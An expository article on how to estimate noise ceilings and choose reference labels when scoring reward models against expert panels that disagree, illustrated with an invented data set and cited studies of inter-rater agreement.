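# Noise ceilings for scoring reward models against disagreeing expert panels

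## Scoring a reward model against people who disagree

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an answer, usually from a language model, a score meant to reflect human preference. Developers use the scores to train the language model further or to select the best of several drafts. Many reward models learn from the choices of ordinary raters, so a developer who wants to use one in medicine or design may ask a panel of specialists to judge the same answers, then count how often the model prefers the answer they prefer. Specialists disagree with one another, and no model can match all of their choices. The noise ceiling is the highest percentage of matches that any model could be expected to reach under that disagreement, and a model's own percentage is hard to interpret without an estimate of it.

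### Learning from pairs of answers

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimize the language model, sampling its answers and rating them with the reward model.

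Raters usually see a question with two answers and choose the better one, which is far easier than writing a good answer from scratch. Some interfaces offer a graded scale of preference strength, but developers commonly reduce the response to a plain choice before training. Both answers can be wrong, as Lambert points out, and the model can still learn from the label which one is better.

The most common design rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons that turns two scores into a probability. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

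P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the model scores A at 2 and B at 1, it gives A a probability of 0.73 of being chosen. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce this loss. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same number to both leaves the probability and the loss unchanged.

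Now suppose many raters see the same pair and three quarters of them choose A. The average loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 between the scores. The size of the gap can thus show how divided the raters were. This information is lost if we only count which answer scored higher.

### Why check a crowd-trained model against experts

Fitting a reward model takes many labels, which are expensive. Lambert treats a six-week contract worth about $500,000 as one of the smaller ones. Specialists are scarcer than general raters, and many developers have turned to contractors or the public. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used about 40 contractors. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used crowdworkers, roughly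 20 of whom produced about 80% of the data. *CSPF* (2026), a method for combining several reward models, was adapted on crowdsourced comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. A reward model is crowd-trained for a given domain when its preference labels come from people without expertise in that domain.

Crowd judgments can differ from better-informed ones. The Anthropic team found that its crowdworkers agreed with its own researchers about 63% of the time on average, which it called poor; chance agreement would be 50%. The differences can also lean in one direction. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts identified some replies in emotional conversations as dismissive, and in 48% of those conversations at least one crowd annotator judged the reply validating or understanding.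 That percentage depends on how many annotators read each conversation, so it suggests a recurring misreading but does not measure the average crowdworker's error rate.

General-purpose models can miss expert preferences too. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own recent preprints, and built 5,000 test pairs from the ratings. The best of three leading public reward models picked the idea the scientist had rated higher on 53% of pairs for feasibility, 55% for probability of being true and 49% for novelty, which is close to guessing. A model the team trained on scientists' ratings reached 69% on novelty in biology. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) found something similar in graphic design. They had panels of five professional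 designers, paid about $90 an hour, compare images, and none of the nine existing systems they tested agreed with the panel's majority more than 55% of the time.

Experts don't always agree on the right answer. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) presented 50 clinical cases to 25 physicians. The pair of physicians who agreed least chose the same action in 38% of the cases, and the pair who agreed most did so in 82%.

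### The basic terms

An expert panel is a group of domain experts who independently judge the same answer pairs. Their labels form the reference for scoring the reward model, either as individual experts' choices, a majority vote or vote shares. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model gives the higher score to the answer preferred in the reference.

Within a single pair of answers, an answer's vote share is the probability that a randomly drawn expert prefers it. If three quarters of all cardiologists would choose answer A over answer B, the vote share of A is 0.75. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, compare each rater's label to a random draw from an urn. If the urn holds eight orange balls and two blue ones, the chance of drawing orange is 0.8. The analyst sees only a few draws, not the urn's full contents. This model treats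 raters as interchangeable, which Resnick and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification, since real raters can differ in systematic ways.

The majority view is the answer that more than half of the expert population would prefer. For the cardiologists it is A, even if a panel of five votes three to two for B. A pair with a vote share of exactly 0.50 has no majority view.

Inter-expert agreement is how often two experts drawn at random prefer the same answer. Two experts agree when both choose A or both choose B, so on a pair of answers with vote share v they agree with probability v² + (1 − v)². For the cardiologists, that is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. On a real panel, agreement can be estimated by counting how many pairs of judgments match. In the evaluation of *MedSonor* (2026), a medical language model that handles clinical audio, six physicians judged the same 18 comparisons, and 152 of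 the 255 usable pairs of judgments matched (59.6%). The 95% interval is wide, from 46.0% to 73.8%, because there were so few comparisons. The physicians could also declare a tie, which counted as a separate choice, so the figure is not directly comparable with agreement between experts who must pick one of two answers.

The noise ceiling is the highest expected score any model could reach against a stated reference, given the experts' disagreement. On the cardiologists' pair, a model that prefers A will match a randomly drawn cardiologist 75% of the time, and no model can expect to do better. A ceiling has to be stated with its reference. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe places look to people, estimated a ceiling of 0.737 for the correlation between any model and the participants' ratings. The study's own model reached 0.262.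 The researchers cautioned that the ceiling applies to agreement with that participant population, not with an ideal observer.

### Two percentages and three readings

If two experts agree on 74% of pairs and a crowd-trained reward model agrees with an expert on 76.7%, is the model good, at its limit, or better than the experts?

Raters sometimes agree with experts more often than the experts agree with one another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a 2020 summarization project in which paid labelers matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, while the researchers matched one another 73% of the time. The margins of error were two and four points, respectively, so the difference could be due to chance. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) measured how often an AI judge and physicians agreed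 on rubric scores for clinical answers. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians 82% of the time, while physicians agreed with one another 77% of the time. On a set of patient-management cases, the model agreed with physicians less often than they agreed with one another, at 84% compared with 95%.

Each reading of the 76.7% has supporters. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. If so, the invented model has exceeded its limit. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) rejected that idea after simulations in which a model agreed with an annotator more often than two annotators agreed with each other. Bao and colleagues treated agreement between peer reviewers, 61% in their data,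 as a floor that any reliable model should clear, which would make 76.7% merely acceptable. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) came closer to the third reading. Its AI judge matched the majority of a clinician panel on 70.3% of the untied comparisons, against 65.5% for a clinician left out of the panel, and the paper concluded that the judge aligns with clinicians at least as consistently as clinicians align with each other.

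The two percentages aren't enough to tell which of these readings is right, because the best possible score depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs, and very different spreads can produce the same 74%. If the experts are unanimous on 48 pairs out of 100 and evenly divided on the other 52, two of them agree on 48 + 26 = 74 pairs. The best possible model also agrees with an expert on 74, so a measured 76.7% would be above that only by luck. If instead about 85% of the experts prefer the same response on every pair, two of them again agree on about 74% of pairs, but a model that always found the majority view would agree with an expert on about 85%. A model at 76.7% would then have plenty of room to improve.

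### An invented data set

A small invented data set shows that spread. It has 100 answer pairs and five experts drawn from a large population. The vote share for the majority view is 0.95 on 50 clear pairs and 0.75 on 30 contested pairs. On the other 20, the split pairs, the vote is 0.50 each way. A crowd-trained reward model picks the majority view on 48 of the clear pairs and 27 of the contested ones, and picks arbitrarily on the split pairs. Because the vote shares are known here, unlike in a real study, each estimate can be compared with the true value.

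| Kind of pair | Pairs | Vote share for majority view | Chance that two experts agree | Pairs on which model picks majority view | Chance that model agrees with an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50 | 0.95 | 0.905 | 48 | 0.914 |
| Contested | 30 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 27 | 0.700 |
| Split | 20 | 0.50 | 0.500 | none exists | 0.500 |
| All | 100 | | 0.740 | | 0.767 |

The inter-expert agreement comes from applying v² + (1 − v)² to each kind of pair. On a clear pair two experts agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, on a contested pair with probability 0.625 and on a split pair with probability 0.5. Weighting these by the share of each kind gives

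0.5 × 0.905 + 0.3 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.740.

The model sometimes picks the minority answer, which lowers its expected number of matches with a randomly drawn expert. It picks the majority answer on 48 of the 50 clear pairs, so its expected number of matches there is 48 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.05 = 45.7. It picks the majority answer on 27 of the 30 contested pairs, which gives 27 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.25 = 21.0. On the 20 split pairs, any choice matches half the time, which adds 10. The total is 76.7 expected matches in 100 pairs.

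Most of the model's 2.7-point lead comes from the 30 contested pairs. Two experts agree on 18.75 of these on average, while the model agrees with an expert on 21, because an individual expert departs from the majority view on a quarter of them and the model on only a tenth. The model's lead is less than half a point on clear pairs, and it has no lead on split pairs. It still falls short of the 80.0% ceiling against single experts for this data set, and whether its lead makes it the better judge depends on what the disagreement means.

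All figures for this data set are expected values, averaged over every way of drawing the experts and over the model's arbitrary picks, so an actual count would vary around them. If an expert's votes on different pairs are independent, the model's score against one expert on these 100 pairs has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, which is larger than the lead.

The analyst first finds out why the experts disagree, because mistakes and considered differences of opinion call for different treatment, and then chooses the labels to score against. Next, the analyst computes agreement among the experts, both raw and corrected for chance, and estimates the highest score any model could reach. It makes sense to compare the model with each expert in turn, and with panels of increasing size, only after these steps. Finally, the analyst decides whether beating individual experts makes the model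 better, a question that also arises when reading published comparisons.

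## Finding out why the experts disagree

Suppose four of the five experts in the invented data set prefer answer A on a contested pair and one prefers B. The dissenter may have misread A, the two answers may be so close in quality that she would pick A tomorrow, or she may hold a view of good practice that leads her to B every time. The vote is the same in all three cases, but only the misreading is a mistake.

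### Slips, unclear pairs and lasting differences

A slip is a judgment the expert would take back on a second look. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study by Jackson and colleagues (2017) in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice. On cases of atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Atypia is hard to judge, so not every reversal was careless. But a change in an expert's vote that she could not defend counts as error. More votes will average it out, and nobody should expect a reward model to reproduce it.

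Experts can also disagree because the question leaves out information they need. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), legal experts marked the reasons behind court outcomes. Some cases came with only a broad allegation, such as a violation of Article 6 as a whole, and the experts told the researchers that they needed to know the specific allegation. Similarly, if a medical question omits the patient's age, physicians may assume different ages and give different answers, each of which may be right for some patient. The analyst can then add the missing detail and ask again. If the two answers are about equally good, there is no missing detail to add, and an even split correctly describes the pair, as it does for the 20 split pairs in the invented data.

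Other disagreements persist however clear the question is. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 language-model replies to invented mental-health messages. The reliability of their ratings was between 0.09 and 0.30, when researchers usually want at least 0.40. Some psychiatrists scored consistently higher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they described different clinical philosophies, which put safety, engagement with the patient or cultural context first. Three raters can't show how common each philosophy is in the profession. A larger panel could measure that, but it would not settle the disagreement, and treating the minority's ratings as mistakes would mean taking a side.

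Judges also disagree when they have the case file. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) traces some split votes to legal sources that can justify more than one outcome.

One data set can mix these causes. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) had two experts in French law read 1,015 court passages and judge whether the court had applied a particular article of the Civil Code without citing it. The two agreed on 66.6% of the passages. In 256 of the 339 disputes, the same expert said yes and the other said no. Random slips would rarely produce this pattern, so one of them probably read the test more strictly. A third expert settled the disputes and judged that in 43.4% of them the passage only described facts or a party's claims. Stating a fact is often hard to distinguish from applying a rule.

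### Asking the same expert again

The most direct check is to show each expert some of the pairs again after a delay and measure how often the two choices match. The analyst then compares this rate, called self-agreement, with the agreement between experts.

In the invented data set, two experts agree on 74% of pairs, whatever the cause of their disagreements. If each expert decides afresh every time, choosing each answer with a probability equal to its vote share, self-agreement (how often an expert gives the same answer to a repeated pair) is also 74%, because her second vote is no closer to her first than a colleague's would be. If every expert has a settled opinion on every pair, self-agreement is 100%. Self-agreement of 87% would mean that half of the disagreement between experts is lasting. If the five experts each repeat 20 pairs, the estimate of self-agreement has a standard error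 of about four points, which is small enough to tell 74% from 100% but not from 80%.

*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* shows how to build the check into ordinary labeling. Annotators marked over 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages as negative, neutral or positive. The researchers deliberately had about 15% of the tweets labeled twice, either by the same annotator or by two different ones. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On English tweets, alpha was 0.74 for self-agreement and 0.61 between annotators. On Bulgarian tweets it was 0.72 and 0.37, so annotators were much more consistent with themselves than with each other. Lasting differences between annotators would produce this pattern, but so would different readings of the instructions.

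The Spanish labels had a different problem. A single annotator had supplied over 95% of them and often contradicted earlier choices. Self-agreement was 0.25, and agreement between annotators was 0.12. A classifier trained on these labels got worse as the researchers added more. The researchers suggested excluding annotators with low self-agreement and gave rules of thumb of 0.6 for self-agreement and 0.4 for agreement between annotators. Those thresholds come from three-way sentiment labels, so an analyst shouldn't apply them directly to choices between two answers.

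Experts may remember their earlier choices, which inflates self-agreement, so the delay between sessions matters. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days and compared the same responses with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Choices originally marked "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on those marked "much better". Swapping the order of the two responses also helps, because an expert who tends to pick whichever comes first will then contradict her earlier choice.

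An expert may reverse a judgment by mistake or because the two responses are nearly equal in quality. Low self-agreement alone doesn't distinguish these causes, but the location of the reversals can. If every expert's reversals are concentrated on the same pairs, those pairs are probably close or unclear. If one expert makes most of the reversals, that expert is probably careless or tired. Trick questions also help detect inattention. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) included pairs of identical responses in a similarity-rating task, and the annotators gave the top score in 46 of 48 such judgments. Inattention is therefore an unlikely explanation for the changes in 8 of 24 repeated ratings of overall similarity.

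### Splitting the variance

Many data sets contain no repeated judgments, but an analyst can still estimate how much of the variation in the labels is associated with the expert, how much with the item, and how much with neither. The usual tool is a mixed model, a regression that treats the experts and items as random draws from larger populations. It describes each label as the sum of an overall average, the expert's leniency, the item's tendency to be rated high or low, and a remainder.

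Borgohain and Mariathas did this for HealthBench, a data set for evaluating medical AI. It holds 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case consists of a conversation, a model's response and one of 34 criteria, and physicians judge whether the response meets the criterion. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The mixed model had terms for physician and criterion, and the variance split as follows.

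| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder, at the level of the case | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The 2.4% means that physicians differ little in general leniency. A typical physician's pass rate is about 6.6 percentage points from the average (0.066 is the square root of 0.0043). Physicians may still disagree on particular issues. One who is strict about emergency referrals and lenient about hedging may have an average pass rate overall, and the model puts those opposing tendencies in the remainder. Even a clear difference in leniency can account for a small share of the variance. The two French-law experts said yes to 50% and 67% of passages, and that gap accounts for only about 6% of the variance in their labels.

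The remainder is large partly because the model has no term for the case itself. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute all of the remainder to physicians' reactions to particular cases and their momentary inconsistency, but it also includes differences between cases that physicians agree about, such as one response plainly meeting a criterion and another plainly failing it. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the size of these differences. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half the chance that two graders disagree. That chance is about 22%, so the variance is 0.11, of which 0.004 comes from differences in physicians' general leniency. So only about 0.106 of the remainder's 0.148 reflects disagreement, and the rest, a little over a quarter, reflects differences between cases.

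Very little predicted where the physicians would disagree. The criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variance in disagreement. None of the 300 comparisons between medical specialties was significant after correction for multiple tests. A model using features such as response length was only slightly better than chance at identifying disputed cases. Disagreement was highest on borderline responses, though this is partly because there is little room to disagree about a response that nearly everybody passes.

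Missing information predicted disagreement more clearly. A separate group of physicians had already tagged the conversation in each of 8,526 cases by the kind of uncertainty it contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Cases with disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | baseline |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
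| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement (the chance that physicians disagree divided by the chance that they agree) by 2.55 relative to the baseline. Real medical ambiguity left the odds essentially unchanged, with an odds ratio of 1.01. One possible reason is that physicians can agree that a response handled an open question well even when they would treat the patient differently. Those differences may emerge when physicians choose between two answers that recommend different treatments, so the 1.01 might not apply to answer pairs.

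The tags explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so we can't separate settled opinions about particular cases from judgments that would change on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest, based on the pathology result, that momentary inconsistency might make up 20% to 40% of the unexplained variation, but they have no data to test this and call repeat judgments the highest priority for further work. In addition, 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, and when two graders disagree, we can't tell which of them holds the more common view.

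An analyst working with answer pairs needs to label each choice by a property of the chosen answer, such as being longer or more cautious, because this can reveal an expert's steady tendency. If the label only records whether the expert chose the left answer, and the order is random, it carries no information about the expert, and the expert's share of the variance will be close to zero.

### Looking for blocs

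Suppose a quarter of the expert population holds a settled minority view on all 30 contested pairs in the invented data, and everyone else holds the majority view. Two experts drawn at random still agree on 62.5% of these pairs on average, the same as if every expert had independently chosen the majority view on each pair with 75% probability. But two experts from the same bloc agree on all 30, and two from different blocs agree on none. The analyst can find such blocs by calculating the agreement rate for every two experts and grouping those who agree often. If all the rates are close to 62.5%, the dissent is scattered.

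Some evidence suggests that blocs are common. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined two data sets with repeated human judgments and found that disagreement often formed clusters or opposite poles, rather than the scatter around an average that random error would produce. On one factor the psychiatrists rated, alpha was −0.203, meaning they agreed less than chance would predict. This can happen when raters apply opposing standards.

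A small panel can easily miss a bloc. If a quarter of the experts belong to it, a random panel of five contains none of them 24% of the time and exactly one 40% of the time. That lone member can look like an unreliable expert, because both disagree with the rest of the panel. A second round of judgments usually distinguishes a committed dissenter from an unreliable expert, since only the latter will contradict herself. Jafari and colleagues' interviews suggest also asking the dissenter for reasons.

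### Testing against independent errors

The last check asks whether experts depart from some fixed standard on the same pairs. The standard could be a formula, a written rule or the choices of the reward model itself. If one expert departs from it on a share e₁ of the pairs and another on a share e₂, and they do so independently, they disagree whenever exactly one of them departs from it. Their expected disagreement is

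e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁).

If two experts disagree less often than the formula predicts, they tend to depart from the majority on the same pairs, but this may happen only because some pairs are harder than others. In the invented data, 80 pairs have a majority view, and an expert departs from it on 12.5% of them on average. The formula predicts that two experts will disagree on 2 × 0.125 × 0.875 = 21.9% of these pairs, but they actually disagree on 20.0%. The whole gap arises because every expert departs more often on the 30 contested pairs than on the 50 clear ones, which the formula ignores. Applied separately to the clear and the contested pairs, it predicts 9.5% and 37.5%, which are exactly the true rates.

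In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026), ten researchers in materials science or condensed-matter physics judged the same 200 pairs of crystals, choosing the crystal in each pair whose electrons had the flatter energy band near a particular energy level. The fixed standard was a numerical score for flatness. The majority of the experts agreed with this score on 83.4% of the crystal pairs where both gave a winner. Of the 45 possible pairs of experts, 44 disagreed less often than they would have if their errors were independent.

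To allow for difficulty, the researchers sorted the comparisons into four, five or ten groups by how far apart the two scores were, and made the prediction within each group. Observed disagreement was still 7.5 to 8.4 percentage points below the prediction. Because differences in score capture only part of the difficulty, they also built a null model, which simulates experts who have no shared criterion but find some pairs harder than others. Each simulated expert voted independently. The chance of a vote matching the score on a given pair was the share of real votes that had matched it, or 50% if that share was lower. A hard pair could thus reduce the simulated experts to guessing but could not make them tend to vote against the score.

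The simulated experts also disagreed less than the formula predicted, by 3.6 points on average. The real gap with the same ten groups was 7.5 points, and none of the 400 simulations reached it. The count of 44 out of 45 was much weaker evidence, because it appeared in 4% to 9% of the simulations. On six real comparisons, at least eight experts made a choice and no more than a fifth of them sided with the score. The simulations produced 0.48 such comparisons on average and never more than four.

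These results support the researchers' claim that the experts share a criterion that the score leaves out. They don't show that the criterion is correct, since a misleading diagram could push most experts toward the same wrong choice. Accidental votes seem to explain little of the disagreement with the score. In a separate set of 3,504 votes, 21% went against the score, while the researchers estimated that about 5% were reversed by mistake (95% interval 0.8% to 9.2%). If experts depart from a crowd-trained reward model in this way, the analyst should suspect that the model has missed something they value.

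For part of the separate set, the researchers also excluded one expert who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time. This rule can remove someone who consistently disagrees as well as careless voters, so excluding people for low self-agreement is safer.

### Reward models on contested pairs

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why annotators disagreed in two collections of answer pairs, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with three to five annotators per pair. The annotators had diverging preferences on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers sorted samples of these pairs by cause, allowing several causes for one pair. Length and detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, unclear prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. The researchers concluded that most disagreement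 came from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. But they worked from the text of the answers and didn't ask the annotators to choose again, so some of these preferences may have been less settled than they looked.

The reward models' score gaps were about as large on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. The test was how often the score gap ranked a contested pair as more divisive than an agreed one, where guessing would give 0.5. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority votes scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, and training on every individual vote made little difference. A model that predicted a spread of possible scores for each answer did better on MultiPref, at 0.615, and chose the preferred answer just as often as the standard model. That is still a weak signal, so a developer who wants to know which pairs divide specialists has to ask them.

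Later work found the same weakness and tried other ways to represent disagreement. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), one reward model's correlation with human preference scores was 0.25 on all 500 pairs tested and 0.11 on the 325 most disputed. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because people's average preference is less certain when they disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) combined eight reward models with different preferences, and the group matched the share of votes for each answer better than any single model could. *Diffusion Reward Models* predicts a full distribution of scores, which had several peaks more often when human ratings were further apart. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains a model to predict both an average score and its spread, using the share of annotators who chose each answer. All three methods relied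 on data with several human judgments per item, the same kind of labels a developer would need from a specialist panel.

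## Choosing the expert labels to score against

Suppose the reward model prefers A on the contested pair where four of the five experts chose A. The analyst can compare the model with each expert and average the results, which gives 0.8 for this pair, or compare it with the majority vote, which gives 1. The experts can also discuss the pair until they agree on a label, or a statistical model can infer one from the votes and each expert's record. In both cases, the reward model gets 1 if the label is A and 0 if it is B. The analyst can also keep the vote share, here 80% for A, and measure how close the reward model's probability for A is to it.

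### One model, two scores

The invented reward model matches a randomly drawn expert on 76.7% of pairs. Its score against the majority of five depends on how often five experts find the majority view. On a contested pair, where the vote share is 0.75, at least three of the five vote for it with probability

10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ = 0.896.

The same formula gives 0.999 on a clear pair and 0.5 for either answer on a split pair. The model picks the majority view on 27 of the 30 contested pairs, so its expected number of matches on those pairs is 27 × 0.896 + 3 × 0.104 = 24.5. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

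| Reference | Matches on 50 clear pairs | Matches on 30 contested pairs | Matches on 20 split pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random expert | 45.70 | 21.00 | 10.00 | 76.7% |
| Majority of three | 47.67 | 23.25 | 10.00 | 80.9% |
| Majority of five | 47.95 | 24.52 | 10.00 | 82.5% |
| Majority view (coin toss on split pairs) | 48.00 | 27.00 | 10.00 | 85.0% |

The model's choices are the same in every row. Its score rises because a larger panel finds the majority view more often, and the model usually picks that view too. A developer who compared the 82.5% with the 74% agreement between two experts, which Resnick and colleagues warn against, would report a lead of 8.5 points, but the lead against single experts is 2.7 points. Readers can't interpret a score without knowing which labels it was computed against. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability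 from Human Label Variation*, separates scoring against a random annotator, a majority vote and a full distribution of labels, and names the method in every results table.

### Two questions about the task

Resnick and colleagues choose the reference by asking two questions. The first is whether each item has an objectively right answer. They call this property objectivity. Whether a scan shows a tumor has a right answer, but which of two jokes is funnier depends on the listener. Some tasks can be treated either way. A platform may decide that its written policy determines whether a post is dehumanizing, so split votes only mean the post is hard to judge. Or it may treat a post that 90% of raters call dehumanizing as worse than one that 60% do.

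The second question, called equanimity, is whether an error does the same harm on an obvious item as on a borderline one. A missed tumor harms the patient equally whether most radiologists would have seen it or only a few, but the hospital may face more legal trouble if 90% of radiologists would have caught it.

| Is there a right answer? | Are all errors equally bad? | What to score against |
|---|---|---|
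| No | Either | Each expert separately, then average |
| Yes | No, obvious errors are worse | Each expert separately, then average |
| Yes, and someone can check it | Yes | The right answer itself |
| Yes, but nobody can check it | Yes | No choice has a theoretical justification |

The average in the second row is a practical choice because it comes directly from the experts' labels, though other formulas could also penalize obvious errors more heavily.

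A test set for a medical reward model can contain several of these cases. If two answers give different doses of a drug and one dose is dangerous, the analyst can look up the dose instead of taking a vote. If both answers are medically sound but break bad news differently, experts may reasonably prefer either. It makes sense to ask the two questions for each group of pairs and report the groups separately.

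### The argument for one expert at a time

Where there is no right answer, Resnick and colleagues define a model's value as its expected score against a randomly drawn member of the population. They call this subjective utility. For reward models, let vᵢ be the vote share of the answer that the model prefers on pair i. Over n pairs, the utility is

U = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n.

If we draw one expert's label for each pair and give the model 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, its expected mark on pair i is 1 × vᵢ + 0 × (1 − vᵢ) = vᵢ. Its average mark over all pairs is therefore an unbiased estimate of U. Averaging the scores from five experts leaves the expected value unchanged and reduces the effect of chance.

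A majority vote exaggerates margins. Suppose 60% of experts prefer the model's answer on every pair, so that U is 0.6. The majority of a three-expert panel then prefers the model's answer 64.8% of the time, and the majority of a five-expert panel does so 68.3% of the time. This figure approaches 100% as the panel grows.

The exaggeration can also reverse the order of two models. Resnick and colleagues give an example with yes-or-no labels, which carries over to answer pairs. One model always prefers the longer answer and another always prefers the shorter. On 35% of pairs, 90% of experts prefer the longer answer, and on the other 65% only 30% do. The model that prefers longer answers matches a random expert on 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.3 = 51% of pairs, and the other model on 49%. If the label is instead the majority vote of three experts, the chance that it favors the longer answer rises from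 90% to 97.2% on the first group of pairs and falls from 30% to 21.6% on the second. The model that prefers longer answers then scores 48.1% and the other 51.9%, and larger panels widen this gap.

The two methods also penalize errors differently. In the invented data, under the averaging method, a model that picks the minority answer loses 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 of a match on a clear pair, 0.50 on a contested pair, and nothing on a split pair. Against the majority view, it loses a whole match on a clear or a contested pair, even though a quarter of experts would agree with its choice on the contested pair.

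The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the definition of utility. An analyst who wants to know how often the model would please a random cardiologist should accept that definition. If the analyst instead wants to know how often the model finds the answer most cardiologists prefer, the average is the biased estimate. The underlying disagreement is about whether a minority preference has value of its own.

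The proof also assumes that each vote reports the expert's considered judgment, and accidental votes violate this assumption. Suppose experts accidentally reverse 5% of their votes, about the rate that Okabe and colleagues estimated for their materials scientists. A model that matched the experts' considered choices on 90% of pairs would then score 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%. If accidental reversals are equally common on all pairs, every model's distance from 50% shrinks by the same factor, so the order of the models stays the same. Reversals concentrated on certain pairs could change the order, but Resnick and colleagues leave the question of when this happens to future work.

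### A right answer that nobody can check

Choosing labels is hardest when each item has a right answer that can't be looked up and every error is equally harmful. Resnick and colleagues show that no finite panel can be relied on to give the true score. In one of their simulated examples, a classifier is right on 99% of items, while human raters err on 20% of the positive items and 30% of the negative ones. The classifier scores 74% against one rater and 88% against the majority of five.

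The score can also be too high if the model and the experts make the same mistakes. Suppose the experts' labels are right on 90% of items. A perfect model then scores 90% against them, but so does a model that is right on only 80%, if it repeats all of the experts' mistakes and makes its own on another 10%. Without knowing how the errors overlap, the analyst can't tell the two models apart by their scores.

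Larger panels don't always rank two models more reliably either. In an example from the same paper, the right answer on each pair is the one more than half the experts prefer. Two models, M and N, do well on different pairs.

| Share of pairs | Experts who pick the right answer | M is right on | N is right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 90% | 60% |
| 40% | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| 40% | 54% | 80% | 50% |

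M is right on 74% of all pairs and N on 64%. Against a single expert, M scores 61.52% and N scores 61.44%, so the order is correct. Against a majority of three, M scores 63.14% and N scores 63.31%, and the order is reversed.

The vote of three raises the experts' accuracy from 90% to 97.2% on the pairs where N is better, but only from 54% to 56% on the nearly even pairs, where M has its largest lead. Scoring against the vote instead of a single expert therefore helps N more than M. By the same calculation, a panel of five also ranks M and N in the wrong order, but a panel of seven ranks them correctly.

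These margins are under 0.2 points, far too small to measure on a few hundred pairs, and Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that the reversals in their examples are small. The loss of M's ten-point lead is more worrying in practice, because the two models would look nearly tied when scored against any panel of up to seven experts.

Resnick and colleagues think this case is uncommon, since an objective answer usually emerges eventually and obvious errors usually do more harm than borderline ones. It may be more common in tests of expert advice, because many of them use invented patients or clients whose outcomes never become known, and a patient has reason to care equally about every wrong answer. The analyst can still look for outside evidence on a sample of pairs, such as a published guideline or a drug reference.

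### The case for one label per pair

A majority vote removes most accidental errors. If all experts hold the same view of a pair but each votes against it by accident 5% of the time, a single label is wrong 5% of the time and the majority of five about 0.1% of the time. The gain is smaller when opinions differ. On a contested pair, a single expert departs from the view most experts hold 25% of the time, and the majority of five does so 10.4% of the time. On a split pair, the majority of five is still equally likely to favor either response.

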